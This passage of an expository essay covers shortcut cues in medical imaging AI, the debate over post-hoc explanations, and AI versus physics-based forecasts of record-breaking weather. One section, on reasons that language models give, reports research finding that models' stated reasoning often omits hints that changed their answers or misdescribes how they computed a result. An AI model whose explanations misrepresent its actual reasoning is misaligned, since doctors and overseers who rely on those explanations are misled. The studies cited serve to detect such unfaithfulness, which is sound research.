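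Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. The same kind of classifier reached 56.0% after training on X-rays with equal numbers of each combination of collapsed lung and drain, so the drains probably caused most of the difference. But 56% is close to guessing, and each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

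Pierson and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they checked their predictions within each racial group. The comparison requires records of the suspected cue. They had each patient's race, but many X-ray collections contain no reliable information about drains.

Neither test shows whether a cue is a real sign of disease. Editing out the white patch of pneumonia would also change a good classifier's answer. To decide whether an unfamiliar cue is an artefact, researchers need to know how it gets into the image. They can ask whether it appears before diagnosis, whether it predicts the outcome at hospitals with different equipment and habits, and whether treating what it indicates helps patients. For the knee network, a trial could offer surgery to people with a low grade but high predicted pain. If surgery relieved their pain much more than other care did, the network would have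 detected something worth treating, even if nobody could describe it.

### Heat maps

Researchers who don't know which cue to suspect often start with a heat map, an overlay that marks the parts of an image that most affected the result. A simple heat map shows how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter. If the map is brightest over a marker in the corner of the film, the classifier is probably relying on a shortcut.

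A heat map is less helpful when the bright area is where it should be. A drain passes through the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, so a bright patch there could mean that the classifier detects the drain or that it detects the disease. Pierson and colleagues used heat maps to look for artefacts and found none, but the maps couldn't show which features of the knee mattered. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin illustrates this limitation with two heat maps of the same photograph of a husky. The map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

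Some maps don't depend much on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values inside a network with random ones, which destroyed its ability to classify images. Several methods still produced sensible-looking maps, probably because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Other methods passed the test, including Grad-CAM, now one of the most common. A later study by Adebayo and colleagues suggested that explanations may not be effective at revealing shortcuts that users don't already suspect.

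Covering the highlighted areas is a useful check on a map. When Gichoya and colleagues did this, the AUC for predicting race fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher, so some of the information must have been outside those areas.

### Newer ways of looking inside a model

Achara and colleagues try to make heat maps more reliable by combining large numbers of them. Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks: the one suspected of using a shortcut, one that predicts the suspected cue (such as sex), and one trained for the medical task on balanced data. They divide every image into blocks, rank the blocks by their importance to each network, and take each block's median rank across all test images. If the suspected network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the network that predicts sex.

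Some resemblance is innocent. Fluid around the lungs usually collects near the bottom of the chest, and breast tissue casts a shadow over some of the same area. OSCAR uses the balanced network to allow for this, by calculating a partial correlation:

partial correlation = (r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

Here r is the correlation between two rankings, T is the network under test, S is the one that predicts sex, and B is the balanced one. Suppose r_TB is 0.6 and r_SB is 0.5. If r_TS is 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, because the overlap with the balanced network explains all the resemblance between T and S. If r_TS is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72, which suggests that T and S share something beyond their overlap with the balanced network.

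For one biased chest X-ray network, the partial correlation was 0.91, and it fell towards zero as the researchers added more women without the condition and more men with it to the training data. A probe would have detected a much smaller change. The researchers also used the maps to reduce the influence of suspicious areas. With photographs of faces, this raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. With chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 26% to 30% for one network and slightly lowered it for another, perhaps because the signs of sex are spread over the whole chest.

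OSCAR needs a label for the suspected cue and enough data to train a balanced network, so it is better at confirming suspected shortcuts than at finding new ones. It also needs reasonably good heat maps.

A sparse autoencoder can help find cues that nobody has suspected. A network represents an image as a long list of numbers, most of which a person can't interpret individually. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few items from a much larger set of "features", many of which correspond to something recognizable. Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the internal activity of a network for chest X-rays. It had 12,288 features, of which only 64 could be active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays showing a collapsed lung from the others, and asked a language model to rate how likely each was to be a spurious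 cue.

The language model had no labels for drains, but it gave high ratings to features that responded to them. It also flagged features for heart monitor wires, text printed on the film and the image's black border. The researchers then penalized the classifier for relying on the highest-rated features. In several versions of the experiment, its worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded the 56.0% from training on balanced data.

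This is a promising way to list possible shortcuts, although the test had only 100 patients. It would be less suitable for the knee. The language model was instructed to flag anything that is not itself evidence of the disease, and it can identify such features only from what people have already written about the disease. A sign that no radiologist has ever described could look just as spurious as a wire. If developers remove such features automatically, they may end up with a classifier that is safer but cannot discover signs that experts have missed.

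### Should doctors get an explanation?

Rudin thinks hospitals should avoid much of this investigation by using models that people can read. She argues that when a separate method is used to explain an opaque model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. The readable pneumonia model that revealed the problem with asthma supports her, since it predicted slightly better than the other methods its developers tried. But that model used a list of facts about each patient, whereas an X-ray consists of many thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually.

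The knee example is also a problem for readable models, because a model that uses only features radiologists have already named cannot find one that they have missed. Rudin and her colleagues partly address this with a kind of network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. A radiologist could look at the matching parts and might notice what they have in common, even if it has no name yet.

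In 2021 Babic, Gerke and colleagues accepted opaque models for many medical uses but warned against explaining them after the fact. Such explanations usually come from a simple model fitted to the opaque model's outputs. They call the result "ersatz understanding", because doctors think they understand a process that may have worked quite differently. Changing a few pixels can also produce a different explanation for the same diagnosis. Babic and colleagues would prefer regulators to ask for clinical trials, and to insist on readable models only where fairness requires it, such as when hospitals decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine.

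Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made the related point in the same year that knowing how a model reached an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes how doctors might also mistake the cause of a model's output for a cause of the disease. CHAI thinks doctors can cope with this distinction once someone points it out.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, by Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), replies to these critics that an explanation doesn't have to be exact to be useful, since scientists learn a lot from idealized models that are strictly false. In one experiment, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they had a heat map as well as the system's result. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Other experiments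 have found that explanations help people predict how a model will respond to a change in its input.

Hatherley and colleagues also report much of the evidence against relying on explanations. Explanations have sometimes made people more inclined to accept whatever a system recommends, and in one study teams did worse with explanations than without them. In another, empty explanations inspired about as much trust as real ones. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors commit to their own judgement before they can see the system's. They also point out that people give biased and misleading explanations. This is true, but it is a reason to be careful with both human and AI explanations rather than to accept either.

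Their defence is strongest as a claim about how well doctors work with a system. It doesn't help much with unsuspected shortcuts, and the paper accepts that explanations may fail to reveal them.

How much a model helps also depends on how people respond to it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that a less accurate but interpretable system may do patients more good, because doctors may refuse to use an opaque system or may misinterpret its output. Whether this happens has to be measured for each system. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a system that estimated a child's risk of cerebral palsy. Its developers expected clinicians to ask about its inner workings, but the clinicians wanted to compare its prediction with their own judgement. When one clinician saw signs of the condition and two did not, they went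 back to the relevant part of the recording and compared what they had noticed with what the system had detected.

### Reasons that language models give

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can describe a mechanism in words. Asked about an X-ray, it may write, just as a radiologist would, that fluid in the air spaces has produced a white patch. But its training doesn't guarantee that such sentences describe how it reached its answer. In the experiment by Asadi and colleagues, a model that could not process images still wrote convincing descriptions of X-rays.

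In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. If the model switched to the suggested option, the hint had almost certainly affected its answer, so an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may no longer be typical, but the test is still a good one. Like removing a drain from an X-ray, it shows whether a cue changes the answer, and it also checks whether the stated reasons include that cue.

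Katie Matton and colleagues did something similar with medical exam questions that same year. They changed facts about an imaginary patient and compared the changes that affected a model's answer with the facts the model cited in its explanation. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

Researchers can also compare a model's stated reason with its internal activity. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total while another computed the last digit, but the model's explanation was that it had carried the one, the method taught in school. In a medical example, however, the internal activity did follow sensible reasoning. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active in response to the patient's symptoms, and suppressing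 them changed the model's suggested question to one about a different symptom.

A stated reason that had no influence on an answer can still be a good reason to accept it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, separate motivating reasons, which actually led to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in its favour. They argue that people can trust a model if there are good normative reasons for its output, even if nobody can explain how the model produced it. Suppose a language model diagnoses pneumonia and mentions a white patch at the base of the right lung. A radiologist can look for the patch. If it is there, it supports the diagnosis no matter what produced the model's answer, and if it isn't, she has a reason to doubt both the explanation and the diagnosis. A doctor who reads X-rays poorly can't make this check, so a fluent explanation gives her very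 little extra reason to believe the diagnosis unless somebody has shown that the model's diagnoses are more accurate when its explanations sound good.

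## Physics-based and AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

Meteorologists have written their causal account of the weather as equations, so researchers can test it separately from forecasters' experience, which is difficult to do with a radiologist's causal reasoning. They can compare the equations' predictions with an AI model's for the same place and hour, millions of times a year. Averaged over all weather, the best AI models now often forecast more accurately than the best physics-based ones. The AI models could lose this advantage in record-breaking weather, which may be unlike anything in their training data, whereas the laws of motion and heat used in physics-based models are the same at 42°C as at 30°C.

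### How each kind of forecast is made

Both kinds of forecast begin with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which meteorologists call an analysis. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave many gaps, so forecasters take their last short-range forecast, which has a value for every point on a three-dimensional grid, and adjust it to fit the new measurements.

A physics-based model then applies its equations at each point to calculate the weather a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches, say, ten days ahead. Many researchers consider the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts the leading physics-based model. Its high-resolution version, HRES, has grid points about 9 km apart. Individual clouds are too small for such a grid, so developers represent them with approximate formulas. They adjust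 these formulas partly by comparing the results with observations, so even a physics-based forecast relies to some extent on past observations.

An AI weather model is a neural network that has learned from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over a short period, often six hours. Each output becomes the next input, so 20 six-hour steps produce a five-day forecast. Most of these models contain no physics equations.

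But the archive that AI models train on is itself a product of physics. It is usually ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre made by combining decades of observations with an older version of its physics-based model. Most AI models also start each forecast from a physics-based analysis, although Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, mention a few that start directly from observations. An accurate AI forecast therefore shows only that a network can be better than the equations at one part of the job, getting from today's analysis to next week's weather, and not that forecasters could manage without physics.

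### Training a model without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested directly whether an AI model can forecast something stronger than anything in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an AI model that is relatively cheap to train, and prepared five versions of the ERA5 archive for 1979 to 2015:

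- the full archive
- the archive without any moment at which there was a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 to 5 anywhere in the world, which removed a quarter of it
- the archive with a quarter removed at random, but all the strong cyclones kept
- the archive without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the archive without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. The threshold for removal was 988 hectopascals (hPa), and the Category 5 storms were below 970 hPa.

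One of the test storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023. The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast this about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The results for all 20 storms were similar. When the forecasts started with a cyclone already stronger than any in the training data, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken.

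A forecaster could not have detected this failure from the usual scores, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weak cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. The networks trained on the randomly reduced archive did about as well as those trained on all of it, so a shortage of data did not cause the failure.

The reduced archive still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help. They get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses. Strong cyclones in another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones predicted that all 13 test storms there would strengthen, and did about as well as the full version on three of them. A network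 seems able to apply what it has learned in one place to another if the process is the same.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts kept a basic physical balance found in real cyclones, where the inward pull of the low pressure roughly equals the outward effects of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, and those from the full version were no better in this respect. A network can therefore forecast a cyclone's strength fairly well while violating this balance, much as the network in the orbit experiments predicted positions without the law of gravitation. This also means that forcing the network to respect the balance might not have solved the problem.

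The test may be somewhat harder than forecasting a real record-breaking storm. Sun and colleagues removed the strong cyclones and the 12 hours before each one crossed the threshold. In the remaining data, every cyclone that approached 988 hPa stopped strengthening, so the networks could have learned that cyclones always stop there. In any archive, no storm strengthens past the level of the strongest one, but only a few come close to that level, whereas many came close to the threshold in this test.

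### Records in 2020

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied real records instead of creating artificial ones. They divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into about 244,000 grid cells and found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In the ERA5 data for 2020, temperatures rose above these records 162,751 times and fell below them 32,991 times, and winds exceeded them 53,345 times. These cases are not all separate events, since one heatwave can break the record in hundreds of neighbouring cells for several days.

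The researchers compared HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over the whole year, all three had smaller wind errors than HRES, and GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller temperature errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times (the time between the forecast and the weather it predicts). The difference was largest in forecasts for the next few days. The results for 2018 were similar.

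The AI models mostly forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less. The AI models also forecast too few records and tended to miss the same ones. If three AI models all forecast that tomorrow will stay below the record, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts.

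Zhang and colleagues conclude that these AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Several groups replied in 2026 that even perfect AI forecasts could have produced much of the pattern.

### Why a perfect forecast falls short on record days

GraphCast and similar models give a single number for each place and time. Their developers trained them to minimize squared error, which is best done by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a cold front is equally likely to arrive before noon, making the afternoon 22°C, or after noon, leaving it at 36°C, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 29°C, although it will almost certainly be wrong. HRES also gives a single number, but it comes from one simulated future, so HRES would predict something close to 22°C or 36°C.

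Now suppose that, given everything anyone can know on Monday, Thursday's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 30°C and a standard deviation of 2. The ideal forecast of the average is 30. Over many such Thursdays it is neither too high nor too low. But if researchers look only at the Thursdays that turned out hotter than some threshold t, the forecast is too low by an average of

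σ · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (t − μ) / σ.

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. About 6.7% of the Thursdays are hotter than 33°C, and the forecast for these is too low by 3.9 degrees on average. About 0.6% are hotter than 35°C, and the forecast for these is too low by 5.6 degrees on average. The error grows as the threshold rises, even though nobody could have made a better forecast of the average.

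Choosing cases by their outcome also rewards bad forecasters. If Thursdays average 30°C, someone who predicts 34°C every Thursday is four degrees too high on average, but almost exactly right on average on the Thursdays above 33°C. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster judged only on disasters has a reason to predict disasters all the time.

This seriously weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' arguments. As Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record*, a shortfall that grows with the margin is not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate.

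However, the same arithmetic doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES had drawn temperatures at random from the same distribution, its forecasts would also have averaged 30°C, and on the Thursdays above 33°C they would also have been 3.9 degrees too low on average. Their root-mean-square error on those days would have been 4.4 degrees, larger than the constant forecast's 4.0. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage on record days. It may have had better information about them or predicted extremes too often, or the AI forecasts may have varied less than an ideal average would.

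Similarly, Wessel and colleagues found that in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of the European Centre's other simulations in more than 80% of cases where a heat record was broken. They say this is because a single simulation is not pulled towards the average. But a simulation that was no better or warmer than the others should have been above their average only about half the time.

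### Zhang and colleagues' own check

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the forecaster's dilemma by selecting all the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. This is fair to an ideal forecast, because the outcome averages 34°C when such a forecast predicts 34°C. HRES still had smaller errors. It also correctly predicted more records for a given rate of false alarms.

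This is good evidence that HRES's lead didn't come only from how the cases were chosen. But both models predicted a record in far fewer cases, and the check used only one AI model. Van Velthoven and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on a coarser grid and found that which model did better could depend on which dataset they treated as the truth.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, looked more closely at missed records and false alarms. The lead author of the original study is one of the paper's authors. They used forecasts for 2022 and included a newer AI model, Aurora. These are their figures for forecasts one to ten days ahead:

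| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, which partly explains why it missed fewer of them than the AI models did. Overprediction can't explain its advantage on wind records, because it predicted almost exactly the right number and still missed far fewer than the AI models did.

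For every 1,000 heat records, HRES caught about 531 and gave 990 false alarms, while Aurora caught 268 and gave 112. A city that considers a missed heat record more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer HRES, if it has to use the forecasts unadjusted. It could also warn whenever Aurora's forecast comes within a degree or two of the record, which would catch more records but also give more false alarms.

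This second option might work well, because the paper finds that the models' forecasts contain similar amounts of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contain the least. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), used the same statistical method to convert each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including for records. The method used the outcomes of the forecasts it was scoring, so the results show what the models could achieve. A weather service might do less well in practice.

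### AI ensembles and record heat

Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by using an ensemble, a set of forecasts of different possible futures. To make one with a physics-based model, they run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 10 of 50 runs break the record, the ensemble gives a 20% chance of a record. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, so researchers can now compare the two kinds of model on the same task.

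Wessel and colleagues did this for heat on land in 2022. They compared the IFS ensemble with Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and with WeatherGen, an operational version of an older model called GenCast. They also included a corrected version of the IFS ensemble, which used its errors in 2018 and 2019 to adjust the average and spread of its forecasts. Many weather services make corrections of this kind. The results for heat records were:

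| Forecast | Records hotter than every member of the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the raw IFS ensemble, three days ahead | Records forecast for every 100 observed, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS ensemble | 39–45% | – | 68 |
| Corrected IFS ensemble | 9–16% | 14% | 139 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 105 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 103 |

The Brier score measures the squared error of weather forecasts, as it does for experts' probabilities. It includes days without a record, so a forecaster can't improve it by always predicting records.

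The London heatwave of 19 July 2022 illustrates the first column. Twelve hours beforehand, every member of the raw IFS ensemble forecast a lower temperature than occurred. A forecaster relying on the ensemble alone would have thought such heat practically impossible.

The figures in the first column come only from days when a record fell, so ensembles that predict records too often also do well on them. The corrected IFS ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it predicted 39% too many. The Brier score and the number of records forecast are better evidence, and the AI models do better on both. The correction also shows that much of the raw ensemble's error came from forecasts that were too cool and too close together, which a simple adjustment based on past errors can largely repair, and not from the equations of physics failing in record-breaking weather.

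These results are evidence against the claim that AI models are generally worse at forecasting record heat, but they cover only one variable in one year. Wessel and colleagues also say that they have not ruled out problems with extrapolation.

### Cold, wind and deeper records

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and three smaller AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They measured how far the weather went beyond the record in units of local variability, so a degree counted for more where the temperature of the month's hottest day varies little from year to year. Their main score measured errors in the forecast probabilities of values beyond the record, including on days when no record fell.

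For forecasts two days ahead, all four AI ensembles scored better than the IFS ensemble on heat and cold. At the level of the old record, their scores were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. Two standard deviations beyond the record, they were 55% to 62% better for heat and 20% to 42% better for cold. The advantage generally shrank in longer forecasts.

The AI models' lead in forecasting heat grew in more extreme conditions, mostly because of how they did on days when no such record occurred. The IFS ensemble predicted about eight times as many very extreme heat records as occurred, and the AI models scored better mainly by giving fewer false alarms. Only 28 of these records occurred (counting each grid cell and time separately), and on those WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than the IFS ensemble's. For cold, 203 such records occurred, and the AI models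 forecast them better than the IFS ensemble did.

The AI models did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of the four beat the IFS ensemble by 16% to 19% at the level of the old record, but the fourth was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, two of the three were slightly worse than the IFS ensemble for the most extreme records.

### Which record of the weather is right?

All these comparisons require a record of the actual weather, such as ERA5 or the European Centre's operational analysis, the estimate from which HRES starts its forecasts. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The two datasets come from different versions of the physics-based model with different grids, and they differ most in places such as mountains, where the temperature changes over short distances.

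The choice of reference dataset can change which model has the smallest errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi for 2020. On the same set of heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against the operational analysis. Each kind of model tends to do well against the dataset it has most in common with. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either dataset, so that part of Zhang and colleagues' result looks more robust.

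Weather station readings are a better test, although both datasets already use many of them. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 stations, and the AI ensembles again did better, but by a much smaller margin. Of the stations' heat records, 50% to 52% were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS ensemble. The AI ensembles therefore missed about half of these records, although the grid-cell figures alone could suggest that they almost never miss one. A forecast for a whole grid cell can easily miss the temperature at one station.

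### Where a cyclone will go and how strong it will be

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared ensemble forecasts of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 by how much probability each ensemble had given to the storm's actual location. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than the IFS ensemble on about 90% of the storms, and an operational version of GenCast did so on 78%.

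This is an impressive result, but it doesn't conflict with the experiment by Sun and colleagues, whose networks also predicted the paths of cyclones stronger than any in their training data. A cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, and these winds are not rare.

FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak cyclone winds, especially in forecasts for the next few days, while the IFS ensemble's bias stayed below 10%. The spread of the AI ensembles also did not reliably indicate the size of their errors. One cause may be that ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds. Both AI models were first trained on ERA5, and later training on the operational analysis did not remove the bias. If so, the problem comes partly from a physics-based reconstruction of past weather and not only from a failure to extrapolate. A family deciding whether to leave the coast may need the AI forecast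 for where the storm will land and the physics-based forecast for how strong it will be.

### Local records and new conditions

In July 2022, the temperature in the United Kingdom reached 40°C for the first time. ERA5 contains many 40°C afternoons in Spain, Iraq and India, however, and an AI model trained on global data may be able to apply what it learned from them to Britain. Zhang and colleagues cite a study with a similar explanation for GraphCast's good forecast of the record rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which resembled past extremes in other regions. The networks that learned about Pacific cyclones from cyclones elsewhere also show that such transfer is possible.

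A local record is therefore a weak test of whether a model can forecast accurately from inputs unlike any in its training data. Nobody can guarantee accuracy under this kind of distribution shift. Some of the records may not have been new even locally. Wessel and colleagues compared the weather in 2022 with records up to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021 and could have learned from hotter days after 2017. Van Velthoven and colleagues used records up to 2021, which avoids this problem, but they could not tell which of their records resembled weather that had already happened elsewhere.

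Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones worldwide from the training data, so their networks had nothing similar to learn from. None of the replies repeats this experiment. AI ensembles may forecast record heat better than physics-based ones and still fail on a kind of event that has never happened anywhere. The argument about averages and selected cases also does not explain the networks' failure, because all 25 had the same design and training method, were tested on the same 20 storms, and differed only in their training data.

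The experiment tested only one AI model, FourCastNet, which is older and produces a single forecast. The model was trained on storms no stronger than Category 2, then tested on Category 5. A newer ensemble might assign a realistic probability to a storm slightly stronger than any in its training data, even if it could not forecast a far stronger one. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same problem because they learn in much the same way.

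The evidence from 2022 supports giving more weight to a good AI ensemble than to the raw physics-based one when forecasting a heatwave a few days ahead. The case for physics-based forecasts is still stronger for peak winds and for weather with no close parallel in the archive. Their equations give a reason to expect them to work in new conditions, and nobody has shown that the newer AI models work in those conditions.

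### Using physics and AI together

Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services run AI and physics-based models in parallel and continue to fund the physics-based ones. A large disagreement between the two forecasts could also be a useful warning. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, nothing in the networks' output indicated that their forecasts of moderate storms were wrong, but a physics-based forecast of a Category 5 storm would have given a forecaster a reason to investigate.

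If an AI model fails because its training data contain no storms of a certain strength, researchers could also use physics-based models to simulate some. Sun and colleagues think this is more promising than generating them with another AI model, because no such model has been shown to produce realistic storms stronger than those in its own training data. However, it is difficult to place a simulated cyclone in a realistic global weather pattern without creating impossible conditions around it.

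Researchers can create examples of extreme storms by altering forecasts of real ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model that lets researchers calculate which changes will push the storm in a chosen direction. In the altered forecast, the storm turned west as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms could serve as training data, but the model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and nobody knows how much this matters.

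AI can also help physics-based forecasting, because a trained AI model runs at least 10,000 times as fast as a physics-based one. Researchers who want to simulate a very rare storm could use quick AI forecasts to guess which physics-based simulations are likely to produce one, and use their computing time on those. Other researchers build hybrid models, in which a neural network replaces the approximate formulas for clouds and other small processes, and physical equations calculate the rest. It is still unclear whether hybrids are better at forecasting unprecedented events.

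### A more decisive test

The best way to settle the dispute would be to repeat the removal experiment with a modern AI ensemble. Researchers would train one copy on the full archive, one on the archive without any examples of a certain kind of extreme from anywhere in the world, and one on the archive with the same amount of other data removed. They would remove the extremes in stages, starting with only the strongest few, because a model might be able to forecast events slightly beyond the range of its training data but fail on those far beyond it. They would then score all the copies and a physics-based ensemble on every day of several years, not just the days with extremes, using direct measurements wherever possible.

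This test would require a lot of computation. Each FourCastNet network took about a week to train on four specialized processors, so 25 of them required roughly 700 processor-days, and newer models usually need more. Smaller versions of the test are already appearing. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an AI model that generates rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme periods of rain from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and then had the model generate 32 versions of each from its first hours of rain. This tests whether the model can produce heavier storms than those it trained on, but only for rainfall, not the whole atmosphere.

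Researchers could also use a physics-based climate model to simulate several hundred years of weather, train an AI model on a few decades of it, and check the AI model's forecasts of the worst storms in the remaining years. Wessel and colleagues suggest taking test cases from collections of simulated rare events, such as those in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025). The researchers would know exactly what happened in the simulation, so they would not have to argue about ERA5 and the operational analysis. But passing this test would show only that the AI model could extrapolate within that simulation, which might be wrong about the most extreme storms.

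If a copy trained without the extremes gave them realistic probabilities, it would be hard to argue that AI forecasts are limited to what is in their archive. If it failed while the other two copies succeeded, forecasters would know that the good results for 2022 depended on similar weather having happened before, and would need to check for such precedents before relying on an AI forecast of something new.

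## When a predictive record should override a mechanism

The doctor with two conflicting reports has to decide tonight and can't wait for future experiments. She needs a rough idea of how accurate each source is in familiar conditions, how accurate it would be after a distribution shift, and how likely a shift is to have happened. She will rarely know these numbers, but an example with invented ones shows how they affect the choice.

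### A worked example

Suppose the classifier classifies 95% of X-rays correctly in familiar conditions but only 60% after a shift, such as the arrival of a new scanner. The radiologist gets 85% right in both conditions, because fluid in the lungs looks much the same to her on either scanner. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

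When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. In familiar conditions, only the classifier is right on 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of films, and only the radiologist is right on 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25%. The classifier is therefore right in 14.25 / 18.5 = 77% of disagreements. After a shift, it is right in only 21%:

| | Familiar conditions | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier is right | 14.25% | 9% |
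| Only the radiologist is right | 4.25% | 34% |
| They disagree | 18.5% | 43% |
| Classifier right when they disagree | 77% | 21% |

Let p be the probability of a shift before the doctor sees either report. When the two disagree, they are equally likely to be right if

(1 − p) × 0.1425 + p × 0.09 = (1 − p) × 0.0425 + p × 0.34,

which gives p = 0.10 / 0.35 = 2/7, or about 29%. If a shift is less likely than this, she should believe the classifier, and if it is more likely, the radiologist. The classifier loses its advantage at a fairly low probability because it is only 10 percentage points better than the radiologist in familiar conditions but 25 points worse after a shift.

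The disagreement is also evidence that a shift has happened, since the two disagree much more often after one. If the doctor starts with a probability of 10%, Bayes' rule raises it to

0.1 × 0.43 / (0.1 × 0.43 + 0.9 × 0.185) = 21%.

The 29% is a probability from before she saw the reports, so she should compare the 21% with the equivalent figure after a disagreement, which is 48%. She should therefore still side with the classifier, but think it only 66% likely to be right, down from 91.5% before she read the radiologist's report. This fits the view in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that an AI system's output should count as one reason among others and not simply replace human judgement.

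### When the expert gets worse too

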